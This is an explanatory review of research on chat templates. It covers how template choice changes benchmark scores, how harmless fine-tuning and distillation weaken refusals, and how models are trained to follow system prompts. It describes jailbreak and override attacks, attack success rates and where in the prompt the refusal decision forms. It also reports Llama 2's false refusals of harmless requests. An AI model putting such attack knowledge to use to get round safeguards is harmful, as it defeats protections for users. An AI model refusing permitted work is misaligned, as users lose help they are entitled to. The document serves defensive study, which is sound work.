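A fine-tuned model should perform worse without its chat template, and early tests of instruction following support this. Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) compared seven open models with and without their templates on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions such as "write 450 to 500 words". All seven scored higher with their templates. The largest gain, for Zephyr-7B, was 39 points, far more than the statistical uncertainty of about 3 to 4 points. According to the article, other benchmarks might not show the same effect.

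Mathematics is one place where they do not. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent, with the model always choosing its most probable next token:

| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 |

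The two base models lose more than 20 points with the template, while the fine-tuned Qwen models hardly change. Llama's drop of almost 5 points shrinks to 1.4 when Wu and colleagues average over 16 sampled answers per question. Fine-tuning has made the template nearly harmless on this test, but not necessary. These models may need the markers less here than on IFEval because a mathematics problem is clearly a request for an answer, whatever text surrounds it. The result is specific to problems that the Qwen models had partly memorised.

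Evaluators have to choose a format, and the software leaves that choice to them. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, has a switch for applying the model's template. Its guide, which uses Hugging Face models as examples, describes several other changes that come with the switch:

- The harness normally puts a space between the question and the answer. With the template on, it leaves this out, because the template handles the spacing.
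- Worked examples become earlier turns of a conversation, with the questions as user messages and the answers as assistant messages. The evaluator can keep them in one message instead.
- The evaluator can add a system prompt, or begin the assistant's turn with words such as "The answer is:".

"With the chat template" can therefore describe several different prompts, and two published scores are comparable only if these settings match.

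Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers. The harness can run these tests through an interface that takes plain text, but not through a chat interface that takes a list of messages. If a model has only a chat interface, the evaluator has to let it write a reply and then find the answer in the text, which adds another step that depends on format.

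### When the scoring is what changed

Research on format sensitivity began with prompts in plain text. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording of 53 tasks fixed and changed only details such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They compared ten random formats for each task. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points of accuracy, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Sensitivity to format persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning. Changing the format could also reverse which model scored higher. In 14% of cases, a lead of at least two points for either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B became a lead of at least two points for the other.

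These models are now old, and the scoring method has also been criticized. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked whether a model gave the correct option the highest probability among the valid ones. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this method, like rigid text matching, can mark a good answer wrong because of how the model phrases it. They tested seven newer models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, and scored most of the benchmarks twice, once conventionally and once with another language model that judged whether the answer had the right meaning.

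On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, as the average rank correlation between prompts, which is 1 if every prompt puts the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the conventional program recognises equivalent expressions, the correlation was already 0.96 without the judge. Automatic scoring can therefore work if the program accepts different ways of writing the same answer.

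The reply does not explain all sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using the judge raised the rank correlation of the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to a sample of questions from each benchmark. The answers to all 12 prompts were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, and mixed for the other 27%. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost level while individual answers change, which matters to a developer whose product uses only one prompt.

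Scoring can also distort the measured effect of reinforcement learning. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared base models with versions trained on mathematics problems whose answers a program checks. Asked a multiple-choice science question, one base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a scoring program that reads only boxes credited only the trained model. Across 500 such questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that program, but 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored by a program that accepted either form.

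Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the reported gain averaged 22.5 points, of which 4.0 remained when one program read both models' answers the same way. Lyu attributes 82% of the gain to answer format. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses independently. The share attributed to format was 86% with a plain question and 79% with an instruction to box the answer.

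These percentages do not apply to every trained model. Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts and mostly scored them with programs that look for a box first, so the figures cannot be used to correct any published result. When scored with a program that also accepted letters in the text, the gain on the 500 questions was only 1.0 point. In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, trained by a different method, format accounted for about 2% of the gain. The larger base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked, so training could do little to improve its formatting.

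Even without retraining, an improvement in a model's answer format can be mistaken for better reasoning. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) re-examines a router, a small network that decides which layers of a frozen model to run. With the original prompt and search method, the router raised accuracy only on the two models whose answer format that prompt had broken.

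### Training on many formats

If sensitivity comes from training on too few formats, training on more of them is an obvious remedy. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of doing this. They fine-tuned four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with different kinds of task. Each dataset came with several "templates", meaning ways of wording and laying out a task, not chat templates with role markers.

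Training proceeds in batches, groups of examples that jointly determine one change to the parameters. Sadrieh and Štefánik varied what went into each batch:

- One template per dataset throughout, as in ordinary instruction tuning. This was their baseline.
- All templates, shuffled at random.
- All templates of the same example together in one batch.
- Many templates over the whole of training, but only one in any batch.

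They also tested two methods that add a term to the loss. PPCL penalises differences between the model's output probabilities for equivalent prompts. CoIN makes the network's internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar, and those of prompts that look alike but mean different things less similar.

Using one template per batch was the most reliable approach, especially for the small models. Scores measured how much an answer overlapped with the expected text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.2-1B's score on its worst template rose from 0.210 with the baseline to 0.363, and Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 0.308 to 0.449. On Llama-3.1-8B, the benefit largely disappeared, and several methods that used many templates lowered the score on the worst template.

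One way to teach a model that all versions of an example are equivalent is to put them in the same training batch. This narrowed the spread of scores across templates, but mainly by lowering the best scores. Sadrieh and Štefánik found a likely reason in the gradients, which give the direction in which each example would change each parameter. For 57% to 64% of the parameters, different templates gave gradients in opposite directions, so their updates partly cancel out in a mixed batch.

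The two more elaborate methods, CoIN and PPCL, seldom beat these simple schedules, although CoIN had the best average on Qwen3-8B. Both achieved what their extra terms reward during training. CoIN clearly separated the representations of prompts paired with their answers, but barely separated those of prompts alone, which are all a model has when it starts to reply. On both Llama models, PPCL gave the most consistent outputs on held-out examples of the training tasks, but lost that advantage on new tasks.

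After every method, a gap of 40% to 57% of performance remained between the best and worst templates. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since Sadrieh and Štefánik used text overlap and option ranking instead of judging what the answers meant. Their tasks mostly had short answers, and no model was larger than 8 billion parameters. They did not vary role markers, so the experiment does not show whether mixing chat templates in training would make a model less dependent on any one template.

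## How safety behaviour becomes tied to a template

Post-training also teaches models to decline harmful requests, and these refusals can depend on the format just as abilities do. Several open models have refused less reliably when prompts departed from the expected template. Further training can also weaken refusals, even if the template stays the same. When a company adapts a chat model to its own task, it trains the model on many more conversations in one format. If every reply in them is helpful, the model may come to answer anything that arrives in that format.

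### Harmless training data

Researchers usually measure this kind of damage with the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), ASR rose in Llama 2 and Mistral models after fine-tuning on harmless data for school mathematics, sentiment classification or code. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples badly disrupted refusals.

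Papers differ on why fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old behaviour while it learns something new. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning on answers written by people did far more damage than fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the same questions, so the damage seems to come from new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

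Harmless examples may also push the parameters directly against safety training, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients of a harmless task with those of safety training and found a cosine similarity of 0.02, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). *When Safety Routing Breaks* did find some conflict among harmless examples. Avoiding the most conflicting ones lowered ASR from 83.00% to 54.20% in one condition. However, ASR stayed above 52% in every condition, so ordinary drift in the parameters was enough to disrupt refusals.

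These explanations concern the content of the training data. The template matters too, because it affects where the damage appears.

### Five templates in training and testing

To avoid a mismatch, developers normally fine-tune and serve a model with the same template. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested what this does to safety. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K's school mathematics under five templates, and tested each resulting model under all five:

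- *Plain text* has the labels "Question" and "Answer" but no chat markers.
- *Alpaca text* announces an instruction and puts headings above the instruction and the response. The wording comes from Alpaca, a well-known set of training examples.
- *Plain chat* puts the question between Llama 2's instruction markers.
- *Alpaca chat* puts the Alpaca wording between those markers.
- *Safety chat* is plain chat with a *safety prompt*, a system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful answers. Meta wrote this one for Llama 2.

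For the safety test, Lyu and colleagues wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. They chose these subjects because fine-tuned models often gave harmful answers about them. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The model trained and tested in plain chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.00% on DirectHarm4 but only 0.26% on AdvBench, an older and easier set of 520 requests, so testing on AdvBench alone would have missed much of the damage.

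The table shows ASR on DirectHarm4 and accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

| Training template | ASR before training, same template | ASR after, same template | ASR after, safety chat | Accuracy after, same template | Accuracy after, safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 11.75 | 40.08 | 0.42 | 32.98 | 23.76 |
| Alpaca text | 16.25 | 57.50 | 0.08 | 33.99 | 23.98 |
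| Plain chat | 2.75 | 11.00 | 1.08 | 33.39 | 30.00 |
| Alpaca chat | 4.75 | 46.42 | 1.00 | 33.08 | 21.76 |
| Safety chat | 0.00 | 18.08 | 18.08 | 33.51 | 33.51 |

When the plain chat template was used for both fine-tuning and testing, fine-tuning raised mathematics accuracy from 20.32% to 33.39%, but it also raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 2.75% to 11.00%. Every other template showed the same pattern when it was used for both.

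In the last row, where both training and testing used the safety prompt, ASR surprisingly rose from 0.00% to 18.08%, which is higher than for the model that never had a safety prompt. When training used plain chat and only testing used the safety prompt, ASR was 1.08% and accuracy was 30.00%.

One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes what the model associates with the safety prompt. Before fine-tuning, the prompt makes the model more cautious. During fine-tuning, it appears before thousands of mathematics problems, each followed by a helpful answer, so the model learns to be helpful after it. If training leaves the prompt out, its earlier effect mostly survives. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model can combine a task learned in one template with the safety constraints of another, but they say that nobody yet understands the mechanism well.

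The best results came from training without any safety prompt and testing with one. Other mismatches between training and testing protected refusals less well. The model trained in plain chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 20.50% in Alpaca chat and 34.08% in plain text, both far higher than before training. Training with the safety prompt and testing without it left ASR at 6.83%. Training with Meta's safety prompt and testing with a different one still caused a noticeable loss of safety.

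### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Lyu and colleagues turned this into a rule called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing": fine-tune without a safety prompt, then add one when the model goes into use. The rule needs no extra data and no change to the training method. (Inoculation prompting, which a later section covers, also trains and tests under different prompts.)

Training without the safety prompt and adding it only at test time lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the training template. Models trained with plain chat scored about 3.5 points lower than models that used the safety prompt in both training and testing. Models trained with the other three templates scored 9 to 12 points lower. Plain chat and safety chat differ only in the safety prompt, which may be why the skill transferred better between them.

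Some of the loss comes from the wording of the prompt. Lyu and colleagues also tried Self-Reminder, which puts a short safety reminder before and after the question. A model trained in plain chat and tested with Self-Reminder had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.17% and an accuracy of 31.26%, both better than with Meta's prompt. When Self-Reminder was also used in training, the ASR rose to 21.50%.

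Stopping training early was no substitute for the rule. When the template stayed the same, accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) generally rose together, so a shorter run preserved some refusals but reduced accuracy. Under the rule, ASR stayed low throughout training.

Lyu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with other models and tasks. ChatDoctor is a set of medical consultations, and OpenOrca contains general questions with worked reasoning. The table gives ASR on DirectHarm4 in per cent, with Meta's safety prompt always used at test time.

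| Model and training data | Before training | Safety prompt in training | Plain chat in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, GSM8K | 0.00 | 18.08 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2-Chat, ChatDoctor | 1.05 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2-Chat, OpenOrca | 0.75 | 21.50 | 2.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75 | 27.00 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 4.50 | 48.00 | 19.00 |

The rule helped in every case, and on OpenOrca it did so without reducing performance. The model trained in plain chat answered 66.04% of easy science questions correctly, compared with 52.95% for the one trained with the safety prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference in mathematics scores was less than a point.

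The rule fell well short on Mistral. The model's attack success rate (ASR) was 19.00%, much better than 48.00% but about four times the rate before training. Training the model in plain text instead gave an ASR of 5.75%, with accuracy about two points lower, so the best training template may differ between models.

The rule has other limits. Most of the tests used requests that the original models already refused. On a published set of jailbreak prompts, Llama 2-Chat's ASR was 15.00% under the rule, compared with 2.00% before training. Lyu and colleagues also could not repeat most of their training runs because of computing costs. Finally, the rule requires the safety prompt to be present when people use the model. A company that serves the model itself can ensure this, but anyone who downloads open weights can leave the prompt out.

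### Llama 2's safety prompt as a default

Meta used *context distillation* as one stage of Llama 2's safety training. The model generated safe responses with a safety prompt present, and Meta then fine-tuned it on those responses with the prompt removed, so that it would behave as if the prompt were still there.

Meta used a safety prompt for all the evaluations in its technical report on Llama 2-Chat, and its official code at first included this prompt by default. Users complained of false refusals, in which the model declined harmless requests. Meta then stopped including the prompt by default but kept it as an example for people who wanted it. Lyu and colleagues describe the change as trading safety for helpfulness.

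In their measurements, removing the prompt before any fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 0.00% to 2.75%, and raised accuracy in mathematics from 6.52% to 20.32%. That looks like a good trade-off for a model used as released. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics in plain chat, however, the attack success rate was 1.08% with the prompt and 11.00% without it. Meta's published safety results also describe the model with the prompt, which developers who relied on the new default no longer had.

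### Adding safety examples

A more obvious way to protect refusals is to include some in the training data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies to the mathematics problems. On DirectHarm4, ASR fell to 0.25% with plain chat throughout and to 2.50% with the safety prompt throughout, so the template no longer seemed to matter much.

But the added requests closely resembled those in the test, so Lyu and colleagues wrote GSM-Danger, a set of 100 harmful requests worded like GSM8K problems. Before fine-tuning, the model's attack success rate (ASR) on them was 4% in plain chat and 0% with the safety prompt. After single training runs that included the safety examples, the ASR was 14% when plain chat was used for both training and testing, and 12% when the safety prompt was used for both. Under Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, it was 4% with the safety examples and 5% without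 them. The examples protected the model mainly against requests like those they contained, while the prompt also helped with an unfamiliar kind.

Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service may also supply harmful examples, by accident or on purpose. Yi and colleagues tested the rule in this setting on Google's Gemma 3 4B, with 1,000 training examples for classifying sentiment. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, the share of unsafe answers under the rule rose from 3.7% to 19.7%. Across five such mixtures, the rule averaged 11.7% unsafe answers, compared with 49.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 22.8% with added safety examples. SafeGrad, the method Yi and colleagues propose, removes the part of each parameter update that opposes safety training. It averaged 4.0%, but it requires control over the training itself, whereas the rule requires only a choice of prompts.

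Another defence deliberately makes safe behaviour depend on format. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), BackdoorAlign puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before each safety example, and the provider adds the same prefix to every request after release. Eleven such examples can restore safety almost to its original level, because the model learns to associate the prefix strongly with safe replies. In tests by Yi and colleagues, a defence of this type averaged 15.2%, slightly worse than the rule with its ordinary readable prompt.

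### Distillation with and without a chat template

*Knowledge distillation* trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. It is a common way to make models cheaper to run. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 models and concluded that distillation and other post-training may systematically degrade safety.

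In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the template affects this loss. They used three teacher-student pairs from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The students refused harmful requests before training, and the roughly 11,000 training examples were harmless instructions with answers. Half of the training objective rewarded matching the reference answer and half matching the teacher. One version of each student learned from examples in its own chat template, and another from the same examples in the Alpaca wording without chat markers. All the tests then used the chat template, as a released product would.

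The table shows ASR, in per cent, on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The utility score measures how much replies to ordinary instructions overlap with reference answers, and higher is better.

| Student | Training format | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before distillation | 26.72 | 12.18 | 19.84 |
| | No chat markers | 27.36 | 29.81 | 24.75 |
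| | Chat template | 30.86 | 39.75 | 29.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Before distillation | 16.04 | 11.56 | 22.35 |
| | No chat markers | 19.18 | 14.25 | 23.63 |
| | Chat template | 51.36 | 19.56 | 30.18 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Before distillation | 36.29 | 17.69 | 22.46 |
| | No chat markers | 34.93 | 17.81 | 23.96 |
| | Chat template | 40.99 | 30.81 | 28.95 |

The chat template led to a higher attack success rate (ASR) in all six comparisons. In the Llama student, ASR and utility both rose sharply early in training with the template, and more gradually without it.

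The students trained without chat markers also gained less utility in the chat template. Gemma gained 1.3 points instead of 7.8, and Qwen gained 1.5 instead of 6.5. Lyu and colleagues reported a similar case. Llama 2-Chat, trained in the Alpaca format and tested in plain chat, had an ASR of 4.92%, compared with 11.00% when it was both trained and tested in plain chat. But its accuracy was 21.31%, hardly better than before training. Some of the apparent protection may arise because training in one format had little effect on the model's behaviour in the other.

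Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the Llama student distilled without chat markers had lower utility but a higher HarmBench ASR than one given ordinary fine-tuning in the chat template. This is a single comparison between two training methods, so it does not settle the matter. Their experiment with mixed formats, in which half of the examples used the chat template, is more encouraging. The Llama student reached a utility of 28.62, close to the full gain, and its HarmBench ASR was 23.06%, lower than with either format alone. Gemma also kept most of the utility with this mixture, but its SORRY-Bench ASR was still 38.94%.

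Budathoki and colleagues also varied the template separately for student and teacher. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the safety loss, but their results are at least as strong evidence that the cause is using the chat template for both. When only the student or only the teacher used it, no attack success rate rose by more than 2.3 points. The large increases occurred when both used it, such as the 35-point rise for Gemma on SORRY-Bench.

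These results support the 2024 account's practical advice, since training in a format other than the one used after release again preserved more refusals, but they fit its explanation less well. If harmless training mainly weakens refusals in its own format, each student should lose the most refusals in the format it was trained on. On SORRY-Bench, this was true of the students trained without chat markers, whose ASR rose by 13 to 21 points in tests without the markers and by at most 3 points in the chat template. But for students trained in the chat template, ASR also rose more outside the template (9 to 52 points) than inside it (4 to 35 points). Results on HarmBench were mixed. Training in the chat template seems to have weakened refusals more generally, instead of only changing how the students respond to that template.

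Measurements inside the networks agree with this. In each model, Budathoki and colleagues estimated a *refusal direction*, the average difference between the network's internal values for harmful and harmless prompts. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.97 to 0.99 after distillation without chat markers, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 after distillation in the chat template. In a small test with 40 harmful prompts per model, adding the original direction to the students trained without markers lowered their ASR, which suggests that the direction influences refusals.

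### Safety decisions at the end of the prompt

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked for where in the prompt a model's decision to refuse forms. They suspected the *template region*, the fixed tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. In Llama 3, it contains the end-of-turn token and the assistant header. Each position in the network can draw only on earlier positions, so only the template tokens that follow a request can hold information about it. They are also the last tokens the network processes before the first word of the reply.

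The first evidence came from attention heads, the parts of the network that control how much each position draws on earlier ones. Leong and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests of equal length in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. When the request was harmful, attention at the final position tended to shift from the request to the template region. One head of Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the header when the request was harmful.

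Attention does not prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers also tested for cause and effect. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's final internal values whether the model was about to comply, and it was 98.7% accurate. Then they replaced some of the values computed for a harmful request with those from a harmless one. Replacing values in the template region moved the prediction strongly towards compliance, even when they changed only a few important attention heads. Replacing values in the request itself had much less effect in most of the models. Apparently, the models stored their assessment of the request in the template tokens and relied on that more than on the request itself.

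This could account for much of what Budathoki and colleagues found. Training on harmless chat conversations changes what the network computes at the template tokens, while training without chat markers does not involve those tokens. They propose a similar explanation, although no single marker explained the loss in all three families.

It is less obvious how this explanation would account for Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. Plain chat and safety chat end with the same closing instruction marker, so training in plain chat changes how the network responds to that marker in both. The safety prompt would have to work by changing what information the network gathers at the marker from the earlier text, which neither group of researchers tested.

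Leong and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks weakened the signs of harmfulness throughout the template region. Their remedy is to keep checking for harmful content after the reply has begun, using a detector built from the template tokens that also works on replies. When the detector finds harmful content, the missing harmfulness signal is added to the network's internal values, which triggers a refusal. In tests with three known attacks, this reduced the attack success rate on Gemma 2 9B from 62–94% to 0–12%. On Llama 3 8B, the success rates of the two attacks that had previously worked fell from 29.6% to 3.1% and from 56.6% to 16.2%. The remedy leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model still has the learned shortcut. Leong and colleagues call it a proof of concept and expect a more robust solution to require changes in training.

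*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the shortcut instead, by reinserting the assistant header while the model is writing. The model's activations at the header tokens separate harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as a reply gets longer, so the model can stop partway through a harmful reply.

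## Training models to follow a system prompt

Meta's safety prompt could make Llama 2 more cautious only because the model had already learned to act on system prompts. Acting on them is partly a separate skill, since a model that follows a user's instructions well may still follow the same instructions less reliably in a system message.

### The same instructions in two roles

Mu and colleagues measured the difference with System-IFEval, a variant of the IFEval benchmark. They had GPT-4o split each IFEval prompt into a task, such as writing a résumé, and its constraints, such as including at least 12 placeholders in square brackets. System-IFEval puts the constraints in the system message and the task in the user message. A control version puts the same constraints at the start of the user message, so only the role differs. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the reply met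 every constraint.

| Model | Constraints in system message | Constraints in user message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.8 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.6 | 77.9 |

The scores have a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the 11-point gaps for DeepSeek V3 and the small Llama are too large for that. Gemini 1.5 Pro did almost equally well in both conditions. Mu and colleagues suspect that Google trained it more heavily on system messages, though Google has not published the details.

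These models date from 2024, and the pattern has since become less regular. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five newer models up to 160 rules for writing an essay, in either the system prompt or the user message. At 160 rules, using the user message instead of the system prompt raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 5.1 for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 1.8 for a smaller Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Developers therefore have to test the placement on the model they use.

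### Fine-tuning on real system prompts

Many collections of training conversations have only very general system prompts. SlimOrca, which Mu and colleagues used as their baseline, has prompts that tell the model it is an AI assistant and must give a long, detailed answer. Almost any good answer satisfies such a prompt, so training does little to teach the model to take it into account.

Mu and colleagues built a set called RealGuardrails from prompts that people had written for real assistants. A *guardrail* in their sense is a rule whose observance can be judged as pass or fail. "Respond only in English" is a guardrail, and "be humorous" is not. They made the training data in four steps:

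1. They collected prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, and removed those that were unsuitable, such as prompts for assistants that need uploaded files. After setting aside 14 prompts for testing, they had 1,850 for training.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the guardrails in each prompt. The average was 5.1.
3. For each prompt, Claude wrote about five user messages that fit the guardrails and five that might lead a model to break them, for a total of 18,497 messages.
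4. GPT-4o answered the messages, with access to tools such as web search and a program for running code.

One of these system prompts forbids any answer related to food. When a user asks about tourist attractions in New York, the assistant in the example searches the web and lists some. When another user asks how to host a dinner party, the assistant declines. The model needs both kinds of example because training only on refusals could teach it to refuse too often.

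Mu and colleagues combined these conversations with seven other sources, including complex personas, tool use and attempts to override the system prompt, to make about 151,000 examples. They fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on this mixture and, as a baseline, on the same number of examples from SlimOrca alone. The model trained on the mixture scored 8.7 points higher than the baseline on System-IFEval. The gain was only 2.6 points when the constraints were in the user message, so the mixture had mainly taught the model to use the system role.

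### Preference pairs that differ in obedience

SFT shows the model replies that obey the system prompt. Preference training can also show it fluent, relevant replies that do not. Mu and colleagues used DPO with pairs from three sources:

- In 9,968 pairs from RealGuardrails, the preferred reply is GPT-4o's. The rejected one is the worst of three attempts by Mistral 7B, a weaker model that broke the guardrails more often.
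- In 10,000 pairs with persona prompts, the rejected reply answers the same question but follows a different system prompt.
- In 10,000 pairs without system prompts, the rejected reply answers a version of the request with looser constraints.

The persona pairs best isolate obedience to the system prompt, because both replies may be good answers to the user and only the system prompt makes one of them wrong. The RealGuardrails pairs also differ in general quality, since a much stronger model wrote the preferred replies.

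RealGuardrails has two sets of tests, both based on the 14 prompts set aside. In 239 handwritten cases, the user's message either fits the system prompt or conflicts with it. About half of these add a list of banned words to the prompt. In 504 distractor cases, the conversation contains 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, which may draw the model away from its assigned task. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample of 134.

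The table gives scores in per cent on these tests and three others. System-RuLES includes rules such as keeping a secret key from unauthorised users, and TensorTrust comes from a game in which players attack one another's system prompts. The System-IFEval scores were measured separately and differ slightly from those above.

| Model and training | Handwritten | Distractors | System-IFEval | System-RuLES | TensorTrust |
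|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base, SFT on generic prompts | 38.9 | 21.2 | 52.1 | 62.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 8B base, SFT on the mixture | 46.0 | 24.6 | 59.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 8B base, SFT on the mixture, then DPO | 64.9 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as released | 47.3 | 61.9 | 66.2 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SFT on the mixture | 50.6 | 29.2 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
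| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO only | 72.0 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SFT on the mixture, then DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 78.5 |

Better SFT data raised the base model's scores by 3 to 10 points. DPO then added 42 points on the distractors and almost 19 on System-IFEval and the handwritten cases, but nothing on System-RuLES.

For the model that Meta had already post-trained, SFT on the mixture raised scores on the two tests with hostile users by more than 20 points but halved the score on distractors. The mixture consists mostly of single exchanges, so training on it may have weakened what Meta's training had taught the model about longer conversations. DPO alone greatly improved the distractor score but made the model easier to defeat in TensorTrust. Only the combination of SFT and DPO improved all five scores, and the resulting model surpassed GPT-4o mini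 on each. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two points.

GPT-4o supplied the preferred replies for DPO and judged the RealGuardrails tests, so its judgements may have favoured models trained to resemble it. Such bias cannot explain the whole gain, because DPO also improved results on System-IFEval, which a program scores.

Stricter obedience sometimes made a model less useful to legitimate users. In TensorTrust, a model should say "Access Granted" only to someone who gives the right code. After Mu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, it resisted 73.9% of attempts to make it grant access without the code, up from 37.6%. But it accepted the right code only 65.7% of the time, down from 92.0%.

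### Strengthening the prompt without retraining

Developers can also change how a trained model generates its reply. In *classifier-free guidance*, the software computes the next token's probability twice, once with the system prompt and once without it, and amplifies the difference:

score(w) = log p(w | without prompt) + γ · [log p(w | with prompt) − log p(w | without prompt)]

Here w is a possible next token. With γ = 1, this is ordinary generation with the prompt, and a larger γ strengthens the prompt's influence. Suppose a customer asks the garden shop about pruning roses, and the reply can start with either a refusal or an answer. The refusal has a probability of 0.3 with the shop's rule and 0.1 without it. Because the rule makes a refusal more likely, setting γ = 2 raises its probability further, to about 0.62. Mu and colleagues also exclude tokens with a very low probability under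 the model, since the formula could otherwise boost nonsense.

On the released Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, guidance raised the distractor score from 63.3% to 78.8% and System-IFEval from 66.6% to 77.2%, but raised System-RuLES by only 1.7 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best γ for each test. After SFT and DPO, guidance added no more than 2.6 points on any test, so training had already provided most of the benefit.

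Asking the model to check and edit its first reply gave mixed results. Reasoning training seems to work better. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model released in early 2025, scored 81.5% on distractors and 93.8% on System-IFEval, compared with 54.6% and 78.1% for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did worse than the best fine-tuned 8B Llama on all five tests. R1's chat template puts the system message before the conversation with no marker to identify it, which Mu and colleagues take as a sign that following it was not a priority for DeepSeek.

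### Many guardrails at once

To see how many rules a model can follow, Mu and colleagues adapted the system prompt of a text adventure set in a pirate-era Amsterdam. They added between 1 and 20 guardrails, each requiring the model to output specific text under a specific condition. The user's messages triggered the guardrails one at a time, in random order. A conversation passed only if the model followed every guardrail, and they ran 100 conversations for each number of guardrails.

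GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, R1 and o3-mini could all follow a few guardrails reasonably well. As the number of guardrails grew, every model's pass rate fell towards zero, though o3-mini did better than GPT-4o. The test had no hostile users or conflicting instructions, and Mu and colleagues found real prompts with at least as many guardrails.

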